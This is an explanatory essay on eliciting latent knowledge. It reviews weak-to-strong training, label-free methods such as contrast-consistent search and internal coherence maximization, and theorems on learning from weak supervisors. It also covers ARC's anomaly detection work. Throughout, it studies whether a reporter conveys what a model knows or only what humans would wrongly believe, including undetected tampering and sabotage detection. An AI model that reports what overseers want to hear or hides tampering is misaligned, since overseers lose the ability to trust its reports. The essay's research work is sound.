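The first and third methods look for labels that the student can learn to predict. This works well for removing random mistakes but poorly for mistakes that follow a rule, because the student can learn to predict those too. If everyone who labels the footage falls for the same trick, these methods will keep their wrong labels.

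Generative finetuning has no counterpart either, because it changes the predictor before anyone trains a reporter. Burns and colleagues used it on some of their reward models, training them further to predict the text of chatbot replies, both good and bad, hoping to make the qualities of a reply more salient. Similarly, earlier research had found that a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews came to represent whether a review was positive or negative.

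The extra training, combined with a stopping point chosen using correct labels, raised PGR on reward modelling to roughly 30 to 40%, about as good as plain finetuning on the other tasks. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the model information that a weak supervisor couldn't have provided.

For ELK, the effect could help or hurt. More practice at predicting human conversations could make it easier to elicit what a model knows about the quality of an answer, but it could also make it easier to elicit the model's prediction of what people would say about the answer.

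## If training without human labels beats training with them, is human simulation ruled out?

In label-free elicitation, researchers train or prompt a model with labels it generates itself, rather than answers from people or a weaker model. This seems to avoid the human simulator, because a reporter that never trains on human answers is not rewarded for copying human errors. If it is also more accurate than a reporter trained on human labels, it seems to be reporting the model's latent knowledge.

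The argument is right that imitation has no advantage without human labels, because that advantage comes from predictable mistakes in the labels. But imitation also has no advantage when the labels are perfect, and Christiano and colleagues still couldn't rule out the human simulator in that case. The outcome then depends on which concept training finds most easily, and that could be what people would say.

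Better results from training without human labels are evidence against human simulation only if a good simulation of people would have scored worse on the same test.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) showed how to get answers from a model's activations without labelled examples. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), later became the first step of the consistency method that Anthropic's agents found in 2026. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both.

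One statement in each pair is true and the other is false. They also differ in a less useful way, because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove most of that difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" statement and the average "No" activation from every "No" statement. It then trains a linear probe to give the two statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, with this loss for each pair:

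loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe for putting both probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. In another test, the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to give wrong answers too. This clearly misled only one model. Its accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS was therefore detecting something other than the answer the model was about to give.

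Burns and colleagues decided which end of the probe's scale meant "true" by picking whichever gave the higher accuracy on the test set. CCS therefore did use one bit of information from correct labels, and it could never score below 50%.

### Internal coherence maximization

In June 2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, introduced a more accurate method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model, without reading its activations. The researchers then finetune the model on those labels or put them in its prompt.

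The full paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, scores a set of labels *D* as follows:

*U*(*D*) = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two terms, and

mutual predictability = Σ ln P(label of example *i* | example *i*, all the other examples and their labels).

To calculate the sum, the researchers prompt the model with every labeled example but one and record the probability it gives to the remaining example's label. They repeat this for each example and add up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can infer from the examples in the prompt.

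The paper illustrates this with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. Suppose we label them false, true, false, true, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 given the other three. The log probabilities sum to 4 ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42. If we instead label the claims false, true, true, false, the labels no longer follow an obvious rule. If the model gives each of those labels a probability of 0.3, the sum is 4 ln 0.3 ≈ −4.82.

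Mutual predictability has a loophole, because if every label is "true", each one is easy to predict from the rest. The second term in the score closes this loophole with simple rules, such as that two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right, or that if reply A is better than reply B, then B isn't better than A. When the team removed these rules, the search nearly always gave every example the same label on a task that compared chatbot replies, but rarely on questions of fact.

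A thousand yes-or-no examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to check. ICM instead uses a search based on simulated annealing, which accepts some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck:

1. Pick a few examples (usually eight), label them at random, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most probable given the rest. The search can also return to examples it has already labelled, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
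3. If the new label contradicts others, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls by an amount *d*, keep the change with probability *e* to the power −*d*/*T*, where the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and gradually drops.

The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the start, but only about a 2% chance by the thousandth iteration. It has to repair contradictions between labels (the third step) before scoring the change (the fourth) because a correct label may contradict several wrong ones. If it scored the change first, it would often reject the correct label.

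On average, the search took between two and four steps per example. Accuracy fell only moderately when the team made all the initial labels wrong.

### The results

The team tested ICM on pretrained Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the others. This table gives accuracy on the test set:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on correct labels | Training on human labels |
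|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% | |
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% | |
| Alpaca: which chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | | 79.7% | 80.5% | |

On the blog posts, five annotators were right about 60% of the time.

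The team also designed a task to be impossible for ICM. They made pairs of poems, counted the one containing the word "sun" as better, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't favor the word "sun". Label-free elicitation can only find concepts that are already salient to the model, whereas human labels can specify an unusual preference like this one.

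They also trained a chat assistant from Claude Sonnet 4. The original ICM has to fit all the labelled examples into one prompt, which isn't practical with long conversations, so they used a version based on finetuning. It splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, relabels the remaining part with that model, and repeats. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and then trained the assistant against the reward model with reinforcement learning.

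On average, the assistant matched one trained in the same way with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues reported in their announcement that an earlier assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku had beaten its counterpart trained with human labels.

The results for reward models are similar. With 5,000 pairs, ICM did slightly better than human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse on Claude Sonnet 4. On two hard test sets where most of the reward models were close to chance, the Sonnet model trained on human labels scored 66%. The team expected training without human labels to do better than training with them on future models with broad superhuman abilities, but this comparison doesn't yet show a trend in that direction.

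### Which of these tests could expose a human simulator?

The Alpaca test can't rule out human simulation, because its correct answers are the majority votes of four people. A good predictor of human opinion could score higher on it than individual people's labels do, without knowing anything that people don't. Suppose that for every pair of replies, 70% of people prefer the same one. Leaving out ties, a fifth person would agree with the majority of the four about 65% of the time, while a predictor that always chose the more popular reply would agree about 89% of the time.

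A model trained on enough individual votes would also learn to predict the popular reply. But the Alpaca training set had only 2,048 examples with one annotator each, so some of ICM's advantage may come from less noisy labels.

The comparison between assistants has the same weakness. Another reward model, based on Claude Opus 4, scored both, so an answer that convinces people without being true could score well.

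GSM8K is only slightly more informative. Its answers don't depend on a vote, but people can check school mathematics, so a simulation of a careful person would do well too.

TruthfulQA is a better test because a model that simulated a typical person would repeat popular misconceptions. An accuracy of 90.9% is good evidence that the model isn't simulating a typical person, but much weaker evidence that it isn't simulating a well-informed one.

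A commenter on the announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* ran a replication and periodically prompted the model to explain how it was labelling TruthfulQA. The model described one group as scientifically supported statements and the other as myths and misconceptions. A model's account of its own labels may be wrong, but this one is equally consistent with labelling statements by whether they are true and by whether a human fact-checker would believe them.

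The TruthfulQA result may also be too high. In a January 2026 follow-up, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues pointed out that the consistency rule for this dataset used the correct labels. It forced all the true answers to a question to share one label and all the false answers to share the other. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the model is sure that London is wrong, the rule labels Rome and Moscow wrong too, even if the model is unsure about them.

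The blog posts give the clearest evidence against simulation. A reporter that predicted the annotators' answers would have been right about 60% of the time, but ICM was right 79.7% of the time, so the concept it found wasn't these annotators' opinion.

The blog posts are still very different from the SmartVault. Plenty of text on the internet reveals its author's gender, so a model can learn how style relates to gender from the facts rather than from people's guesses, but no text records whether an undetectable theft took place. The annotators were also close to guessing, so there may have been no strong human belief for the model to find, whereas people who watch doctored footage have a definite but false belief.

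ICM may also have had less to elicit on the blog posts than it seemed. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the same model scored about 75% when asked without examples and about 78% with correct examples in its prompt. The original paper had reported about 65% without examples. They weren't sure why their figures differed from the original ones, but thought the wording of the prompts might be part of the reason.

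### How high was the bar?

Shrivastava and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same datasets to find out which parts of ICM were responsible for its success. For each method, they measured how much it closed the performance gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples in its prompt.

Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of this gap. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. Random labels don't indicate which answers are right, so the examples must have helped mainly by showing the model what kind of task it was doing and how to answer.

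The best simple method combined two parts of ICM. It used the model's predictions from one round as examples for the next (bootstrapping) and removed contradictions between rounds. It closed 83–100% of the prompting gap. Finetuning models on its labels closed 91–99% of the gap between an untrained model and one finetuned on correct labels.

These results weaken the argument that a model trained without human labels can't be simulating humans if it beats one trained with them. If random labels can bring out most of a model's ability on a task, then a few thousand human labels may also do little more than show the model the task. A model trained on them may not have learned much about human errors. In that case, comparing it with a label-free model is weak evidence of which reporter either one learned.

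How well label-free training matched training on correct labels also depended on the size of the training set. The original experiments used about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000 examples, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points, while the simple label-free methods improved less, stayed the same, or collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggested that larger training runs both teach the model something new and elicit what it already knows. They didn't test ICM itself at this size.

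They had trouble running ICM even on small datasets. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and drifted down to about 60%. They confirmed with the original team that their settings were the same, and other researchers told them of similar problems. Finding the peak requires correct labels, as it does with early stopping.

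### Consistent beliefs that aren't the model's own

ICM and CCS both look for answers that fit together. But people's beliefs, including false ones, also fit together. For example, if a rigged camera convinces the vault's owner that the diamond is safe, the owner will also deny that it is gone.

The CCS loss can be the same for a probe that tracks what the model knows and one that tracks human belief. Take the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" after a theft that humans can't detect. The first probe might give "Yes" a probability of 0.05 and "No" a probability of 0.95, while the second would give 0.95 and 0.05. Both pairs add up to 1, so the loss in each case is the square of the smaller probability, 0.05² = 0.0025.

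Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved a more general result in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, whether or not the rule is related to the answer. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a CCS loss of zero, because the two probabilities add to 1 and one of them is always 0. So a rule that assigns 1 only to questions with an even number of letters has the same loss as the truth.

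The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can represent them. That depends on inductive bias, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what training finds. They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022, and got similar results with other models and datasets.

In the first experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data were no better than chance at telling good reviews from bad ones. The two standard methods detected the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes.

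They then replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone agreed with, and said she thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. This time all three methods predicted Alice's opinion and predicted the review's actual sentiment poorly. Farquhar and colleagues warned that the probes might only be detecting whether the label at the end of the prompt matched the word in the sentence about Alice, rather than tracking beliefs.

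A third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, when she gave a wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. The rest gave the correct answer, although the probes differed only in their random starting points. The two standard methods were mostly accurate. This experiment is the closest of the three to human simulation, because the probes had to reflect an opinion that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

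A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. The label-free methods had found a more prominent feature instead.

### The replies

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, argued in 2022 that a model may represent several sets of beliefs, but if there are only a few, we could list them all and work out which is the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the list would be short, because a model can predict internet text better if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

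Ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of a list of 1,024, but the answers would have to come from questions where the model's beliefs differ from people's, which people can't label correctly. One way around this is to use questions on which people have no opinion. A set of human beliefs should then give probabilities near 50%, while the model's own beliefs might be confident. This could eliminate an ordinary human simulator, but not a simulation of someone who is confident about everything.

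The ICM team replied that mutual predictability solves the problem Farquhar and colleagues found. Mutual predictability does require more than CCS does, because the labels have to follow a rule that the model can infer from examples. That would rule out many arbitrary patterns, but "what people believe" is also a rule that a language model can infer. Suppose there are 100 statements, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.90 if the labels follow the truth and 0.95 if they follow popular belief. The log probabilities then sum to 100 ln 0.90 ≈ −10.5 for the true labels and 100 ln 0.95 ≈ −5.1 for the popular ones. If neither set contains a contradiction, ICM scores the popular labels higher.

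One of the team's experiments fits this concern. They compared ICM's labels with correct labels they randomly corrupted until the two sets were equally accurate. Models did much better with ICM's labels in the prompt. The team suspected that these labels were closer to the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes follow the model's concept of a correct answer, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether that concept is truth or informed human opinion.

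They also discussed whether the models had seen the test questions during pretraining. They thought this unlikely to explain the results, because the models often scored close to chance when asked directly, and because the Claude assistant's pretraining data did not include its production data. This doesn't rule out human simulation, because a model can predict what people would say about a question it hasn't seen.

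In a forum discussion, Wen argued that elicitation and scalable oversight are separate problems, and that label-free methods could work on superhuman models. In the paper's account, people would still write the principles that the model applies and check that it interprets them as intended, perhaps with the help of other models. That check would be missing on questions that people can't judge even with help.

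A commenter on the announcement called ICM an attempt at "some average-case ELK problem" and thought its value would depend on how it performed when an AI knows what people want to hear and believes something else. The commenter was at first impressed by mutual predictability, but after supervising follow-up experiments became more sceptical that it produced the results.

### Datasets where something is more salient than the truth

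Canavan and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks made label-free elicitation look easier than it is likely to be in practice. Those benchmarks usually contained no feature more salient than the truth, had about as many true examples as false ones, and included only questions with definite answers. The team built datasets that lacked each of these properties.

For salient features, they used the mathematics problems described earlier, where a character in the prompt agrees with one of two solutions. The character's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution instead usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Features apparently interfered more when they were more salient to the model.

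In another test, the researchers took political statements that fact-checkers had rated and asked the model whether each was factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the researchers asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. In both tests, naming the right concept in the prompt was not enough to make most methods find it.

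The second problem was imbalanced training data. A developer who wants to detect sabotage will mostly have examples of normal behavior. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware, and scored each method by how often it rated a safe sequence above a malicious one. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75. The probe trained on easy number comparisons didn't use this data, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

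Imbalance did not always hurt CCS. On GSM8K, CCS did about as well or better when every solution in the training set was wrong, but much worse when every solution was right. The first result surprised the researchers, because subtracting the average activations should remove most of the information about truth when every solution is wrong.

For the third problem, they mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that are not objectively right or wrong. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle of its scale. To measure this, they calculated what share of the total variation in scores came from within the mathematics questions. A method that treated both alike would get 50%, and one that was confident only about mathematics could approach 100%. Every label-free method stayed below 60%, as did the probe trained on easy labels.

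In their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain some of these failures. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct because it had found a coherent point of view in the model and treated it as fact. Some other methods had only learned to separate mathematics from politics.

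No method did well on all three problems. Instead of ICM, the team tested bootstrapping, which takes less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. They didn't test finetuning or weak-to-strong methods, and they acknowledged that mixing mathematics with politics was unrealistic. But they warned that in real use, where nobody has correct answers to check against, such failures could go unnoticed until they did serious damage.

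### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make label-free methods more robust. The first was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least some would track the truth. They took 128 or 256 probes and added them one at a time, reversing any probe that disagreed with the group on more than half of the examples.

The second was to add correct labels from an easy task. In one version, they trained a single probe on both the CCS loss for the hard questions and an ordinary loss for the easy ones. In another, they used the easy task to weight a group of probes. Each probe's weight was proportional to *e*^((*a* − 0.5)/0.1), where *a* is the chance that the probe ranks a true easy statement above a false one. A probe with *a* = 0.9 got about 55 times the weight of one at chance (*a* = 0.5).

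Both remedies helped in some cases. On the fact-checked statements, only groups of probes based on the main directions of variation in the activations tracked factual accuracy more than political leaning. They did not do so on the online comments.

Neither remedy is designed to distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator. If most of the probes in a group track human opinion, reversing the ones that disagree will push the group's answer further toward that opinion. Easy labels can reduce the weight of a probe that follows politics or toxicity, because it will do badly on the easy task. But a probe for human belief could do as well on that task as a probe for the truth. If both have *a* = 0.95, they get the same weight, even if they give opposite answers about an undetectable theft.

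## Can average results say anything about a worst-case problem?

Good average results can't prove that a method meets the worst-case standard, because the standard covers every plausible predictor and researchers can't test them all. But one real failure is enough to reject the method.

A real failure is hard to establish, though, because an experiment has to show that the model knew the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues came close to showing this with their quirky models, each of which had learned to answer the same kinds of question correctly when the prompt named Alice. A method may also fail because its settings were badly chosen, which is evidence against that version of the method but not against the idea behind it.

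### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a reporter answers 3,000 test questions and gets every one right. If its true failure rate is *p* and the questions are independent random draws, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If a reporter passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can put its failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, because a reporter that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of tests. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

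The limit applies only to questions drawn the same way as the test questions. If a planner picks plans for their high scores, the failure rate among those plans could be anything up to 100%.

Someone also has to know the right answers. If people grade the reporter by watching the footage, a human simulator could pass all 3,000 tests and still be wrong on every one that involves an undetectable theft.

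Finally, asking one model 3,000 questions tests only one predictor. If a method worked on 20 models, the same calculation would show only that it fails on less than about 14% of models, and only if the 20 were a random sample of the models we care about. Models from one family, with much the same pretraining data, are not a random sample, and nobody can sample models that don't exist yet.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) gives another reason to be wary of samples. Gradient descent has shaped a model's parameters to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, but nothing has shaped the outside world that way. On this view, samples can show how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, but we shouldn't assume that a model with a low loss on 100 random inputs has a low loss on average. This is stricter than ordinary statistics, by which a hundred tests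 without a failure put the failure rate below about 3%. Even that bound offers little reassurance if a failure would be a catastrophe.

### Using experiments to test counterexamples

Experiments can contribute to ELK by producing failures as well as successes. ARC's counterexamples describe what training could hypothetically produce, and researchers can sometimes make a version of one happen. Farquhar and colleagues did so when some of their probes followed Alice's unstated opinion, which showed that label-free training can find someone's opinion instead of the truth.

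Researchers can also test the premises of a counterexample. Most of ARC's arguments against simple regularizers depend on the premise that simulating a person is easier than translating the predictor's knowledge, at least for a large enough predictor. To test this on a real model, researchers could collect questions that the model can answer and people reliably get wrong. They could then train one reporter on the correct answers and another on people's answers, and compare how many labels or trainable parameters each one needs. If the reporter trained on correct answers consistently needed fewer, simulation would not be easier to learn in that model.

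Repeating the comparison on larger and larger models would show whether the truth becomes easier or harder to elicit relative to human opinion. If it became easier, that would be a reason for hope, and if it became harder, that would be a warning. Neither trend would settle what happens beyond the largest model tested. In existing results, the trend has also varied by task, with larger students generally recovering more of the performance gap on language tasks and less in chess.

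An optimist could accept all of ARC's counterexamples and still expect ELK to be easy in practice, because the counterexamples show only what could happen. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would work. The predictor already has to understand a situation to predict it, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that understanding. We would need experiments to find out whether this is true of the models people build.

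Christiano and colleagues expected to need experiments once they had a method that handled the simple cases. By then the theory would have narrowed down what to measure. For example, an experimenter who has read the counterexamples will look at accuracy on cases of undetectable tampering before accuracy on typical questions.

### What the theorems assume

Unlike an experiment, a theorem can cover infinitely many cases, as long as they satisfy its assumptions. Several theorems give conditions under which a student learns well from a weaker supervisor. Each relies on an assumption that prevents the student from just imitating the supervisor, and a reporter trained by people might not satisfy that assumption.

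The simplest result comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their student predicts a number, and they measure both error and disagreement by the average squared difference. They proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor.

In other words, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

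The reason is geometric. Imagine every possible rule as a point, with similar rules close together. The student can represent only some of these points, and training moves it to the one nearest the supervisor. Suppose the truth is at (3, 0) and the supervisor is at (1, 2), so the supervisor's error is 2² + 2² = 8. Here are two students, one more flexible than the other:

| Rules the student can represent | Where training takes it | Disagreement | Student's error |
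|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the horizontal axis | (1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Every point on the plane | (1, 2) | 0 | 8 |

The limited student halves the error because it can't reproduce the supervisor's deviation from the axis. The flexible student can represent the truth just as well, but it can also represent the supervisor, so it copies the supervisor exactly and has the same error.

The proof assumes that the student can represent the truth, that it has unlimited data, and that training finds the best fit. The set of rules the student can represent must also be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two rules in it. This holds for a linear probe on frozen activations. A second theorem allows for limited data and a student that can only approximate the truth, but it adds error terms. The guaranteed gain still comes from the student's inability to fit the supervisor, and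 Demski expected that kind of protection to disappear as the gap between student and supervisor grows.

Measuring the disagreement between the two models takes no correct labels, which could make it useful for ELK, but it doesn't show which model is better. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models' roles, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the disagreement matched the accuracy the student lost. They also tested the theory on real data on molecular properties. The gain tracked the disagreement closely, but the basic inequality didn't hold exactly. On one dataset, the best student had an error of 1.07, while the inequality without its extra terms allowed at most 0.90.

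*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. It also avoids the convexity assumption by blending several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

Lang and colleagues relied on a different kind of protection. One of their teachers labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears in it more often than "horrible", and negative if it appears less often. This rule mislabels a glowing review that calls the villain horrible, but it labels many paraphrases of that review correctly. A student that treats paraphrases alike can copy the mistake only by also getting those paraphrases wrong. The theorem therefore requires that mislabeled examples have enough correctly labeled neighbors (such as paraphrases), a property called expansion, and that the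 student give most neighbors the same answer.

A student that only counts words can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and copy the teacher exactly. The researchers instead trained a linear classifier on a language model's representations of the reviews. For negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% in five training runs. For positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. The theory's upper limits on the student's error were 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones, so it guaranteed an improvement only for negative reviews, which is also where one occurred.

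An undetectable theft would probably lack the neighbors that this theorem requires, because the situations most like it are other undetectable thefts, which people also label "safe". The theorem also assumes that the teacher mislabels fewer than half of the examples in each true category, so it wouldn't apply if most of the thefts in the data were undetectable. Researchers can estimate expansion from a limited sample, but they need correct labels to know which examples the teacher got wrong. Finding the set of examples with the worst expansion is also intractable, so Lang and colleagues approximated it by retraining the student on many different samples.

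### A student that could imitate but doesn't

A student may be protected even if it can copy its supervisor. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, studied a student that can represent its supervisor perfectly. In their idealized model, the supervisor's labels are barely better than guesses. The student has far more features than training examples, and it fits every weak label exactly, using the smallest weights that can. With too few labels, its accuracy stays near 50%, but with enough, it approaches 100%.

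This works because the student's features emphasize the true concept. A small weight on an emphasized feature has a large effect, so a preference for small weights favors that concept. The supervisor's errors are spread thinly over a huge number of other features, where they have little effect on new questions. This is close to the hope behind ELK's simplest strategy, because inductive bias leads the student to the truth.

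The protection depends on how much data there is. Wu and Sahai expected the student to imitate its supervisor once the weak labels far outnumbered the student's features. They also expected this with fewer labels if the student's features gave moderate emphasis to the supervisor's mistaken rule, which is much like having a high imitation saliency. They did not prove either claim. If they are right, adding labels could first improve a student and later make it imitate its supervisor, and an experiment that stopped adding labels too soon would show only the improvement.

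### Relabelling and its hidden assumption

Somerstep and colleagues were more pessimistic about training on weak labels. In their model, the student learns its supervisor's systematic errors. Keeping the student close to its original state reduces those errors but also preserves its original flaws on the task. In their experiments, finetuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on weaker models' mathematics answers often made it less accurate than it was before finetuning. They argued that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms both its supervisor and its own original version.

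Their alternative uses the weak examples as a hint:

1. Put some of the weak model's answers in the strong model's prompt.
2. Have the strong model answer the other training questions itself.
3. Finetune the strong model on these new answers.

In one test, weak models had to talk like pirates. One was asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun* and answered John Wayne, in a pirate's voice. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with other answers from weak models in its prompt, also talked like a pirate but correctly named Paul Newman.

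The researchers compared this with earlier techniques, using GPT-4o mini as the student. They couldn't apply the confidence loss to a closed model, so they approximated it by training on both the weak answer and the student's own answer to each question. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, these were the scores out of 10 on questions from TruthfulQA:

| Method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
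| Relabelling with weak examples in the prompt | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Substitute for the confidence loss | 7.9 | 2.4 |

Bootstrapping passed on both the supervisor's errors and its style, while the substitute for the confidence loss blocked most of both. Only relabelling separated the errors from the style well.

Somerstep and colleagues also proved that relabelling works in their model, which treats the student as a mixture of distinct concepts. The chance of choosing the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. But the proof assumes that the supervisor's rule overlaps with the correct concept and no other concept the student has. This excludes the human simulator, because a concept such as "what this supervisor would say" would overlap completely with the supervisor's rule. If the student had that concept,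 it would fit the examples best, and the student would infer that it should play a pirate who gets facts wrong.

In Awano and Suzuki's theorem, the student "surpasses" the supervisor by learning its specialty while keeping abilities from pretraining that the supervisor never had. The theorem doesn't show that the student becomes better than the supervisor at that specialty. It also assumes a nearly correct supervisor, so the student has little error to copy. In a simulation with two tasks, suitable neurons for the target task came to match the target feature closely (about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and the neurons for the other task stayed at about 1. This is useful evidence that weak supervision need not cause forgetting, but ELK is about a different problem.

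An overseer who lacks correct labels can't fully check the assumptions of any of these theorems for a particular model. In later work, ARC looks for guarantees in the model's own computation instead.

### ARC's work after the 2021 report

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. After the 2022 prize contest, ARC tried a different approach.

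The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the report, aims to distinguish real safety from tampering by the reasons behind the predictor's forecast. If developers understood why the predictor usually forecasts a safe-looking diamond, they could flag any case where it did so for a different reason. They wouldn't need a reporter to translate the predictor's concepts into human terms.

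To make this work, ARC needed a precise definition of the reason for a model's output. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of ARC discussed *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper about how to make heuristic arguments in mathematics precise. A heuristic argument gives a best estimate rather than a proof, often by treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. ARC hoped that making these arguments precise would provide a definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

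*A Mike's-Eye View* illustrates the difference between a heuristic argument and ordinary sampling with a question about whole numbers. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (a little over a billion). Suppose we check 100 of them and find that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. Sampling assumes the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones, so it estimates the average as 20/100 = 0.2. A heuristic argument starts from an average of zero and treats the scores as unrelated, so the 100 results don't change its estimate for the other numbers. Its estimate of the overall average is therefore 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

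The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted to apply the same kind of reasoning to neural networks, partly to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic even if it had never done so in a test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how the center's work in 2025 came to focus on the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

*Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is one in 10¹⁸, so finding the catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials. If we know the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples, and multiply the results. But if the conditions always occurred together, the catastrophe would be a trillion times more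 likely than this estimate. ARC therefore wants to learn from the network itself how its parts are related.

Early experiments on small language models had mixed results. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling. But *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reports that the method inspired by heuristic explanations did not beat red-teaming, which searches directly for inputs that cause the rare behavior.

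### Criticism from a former researcher

David Matolcsi worked as a theorist at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for a little more than a year. In May 2025 he published a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, explaining why he had become sceptical. In one post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he wrote that it is always somewhat unclear what it means to have explained a model's behavior well enough. ARC had made the question more concrete by deciding that a good explanation should make it possible to detect anomalies and estimate low probabilities. Matolcsi described obstacles to both. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC recommended the series to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its plans.

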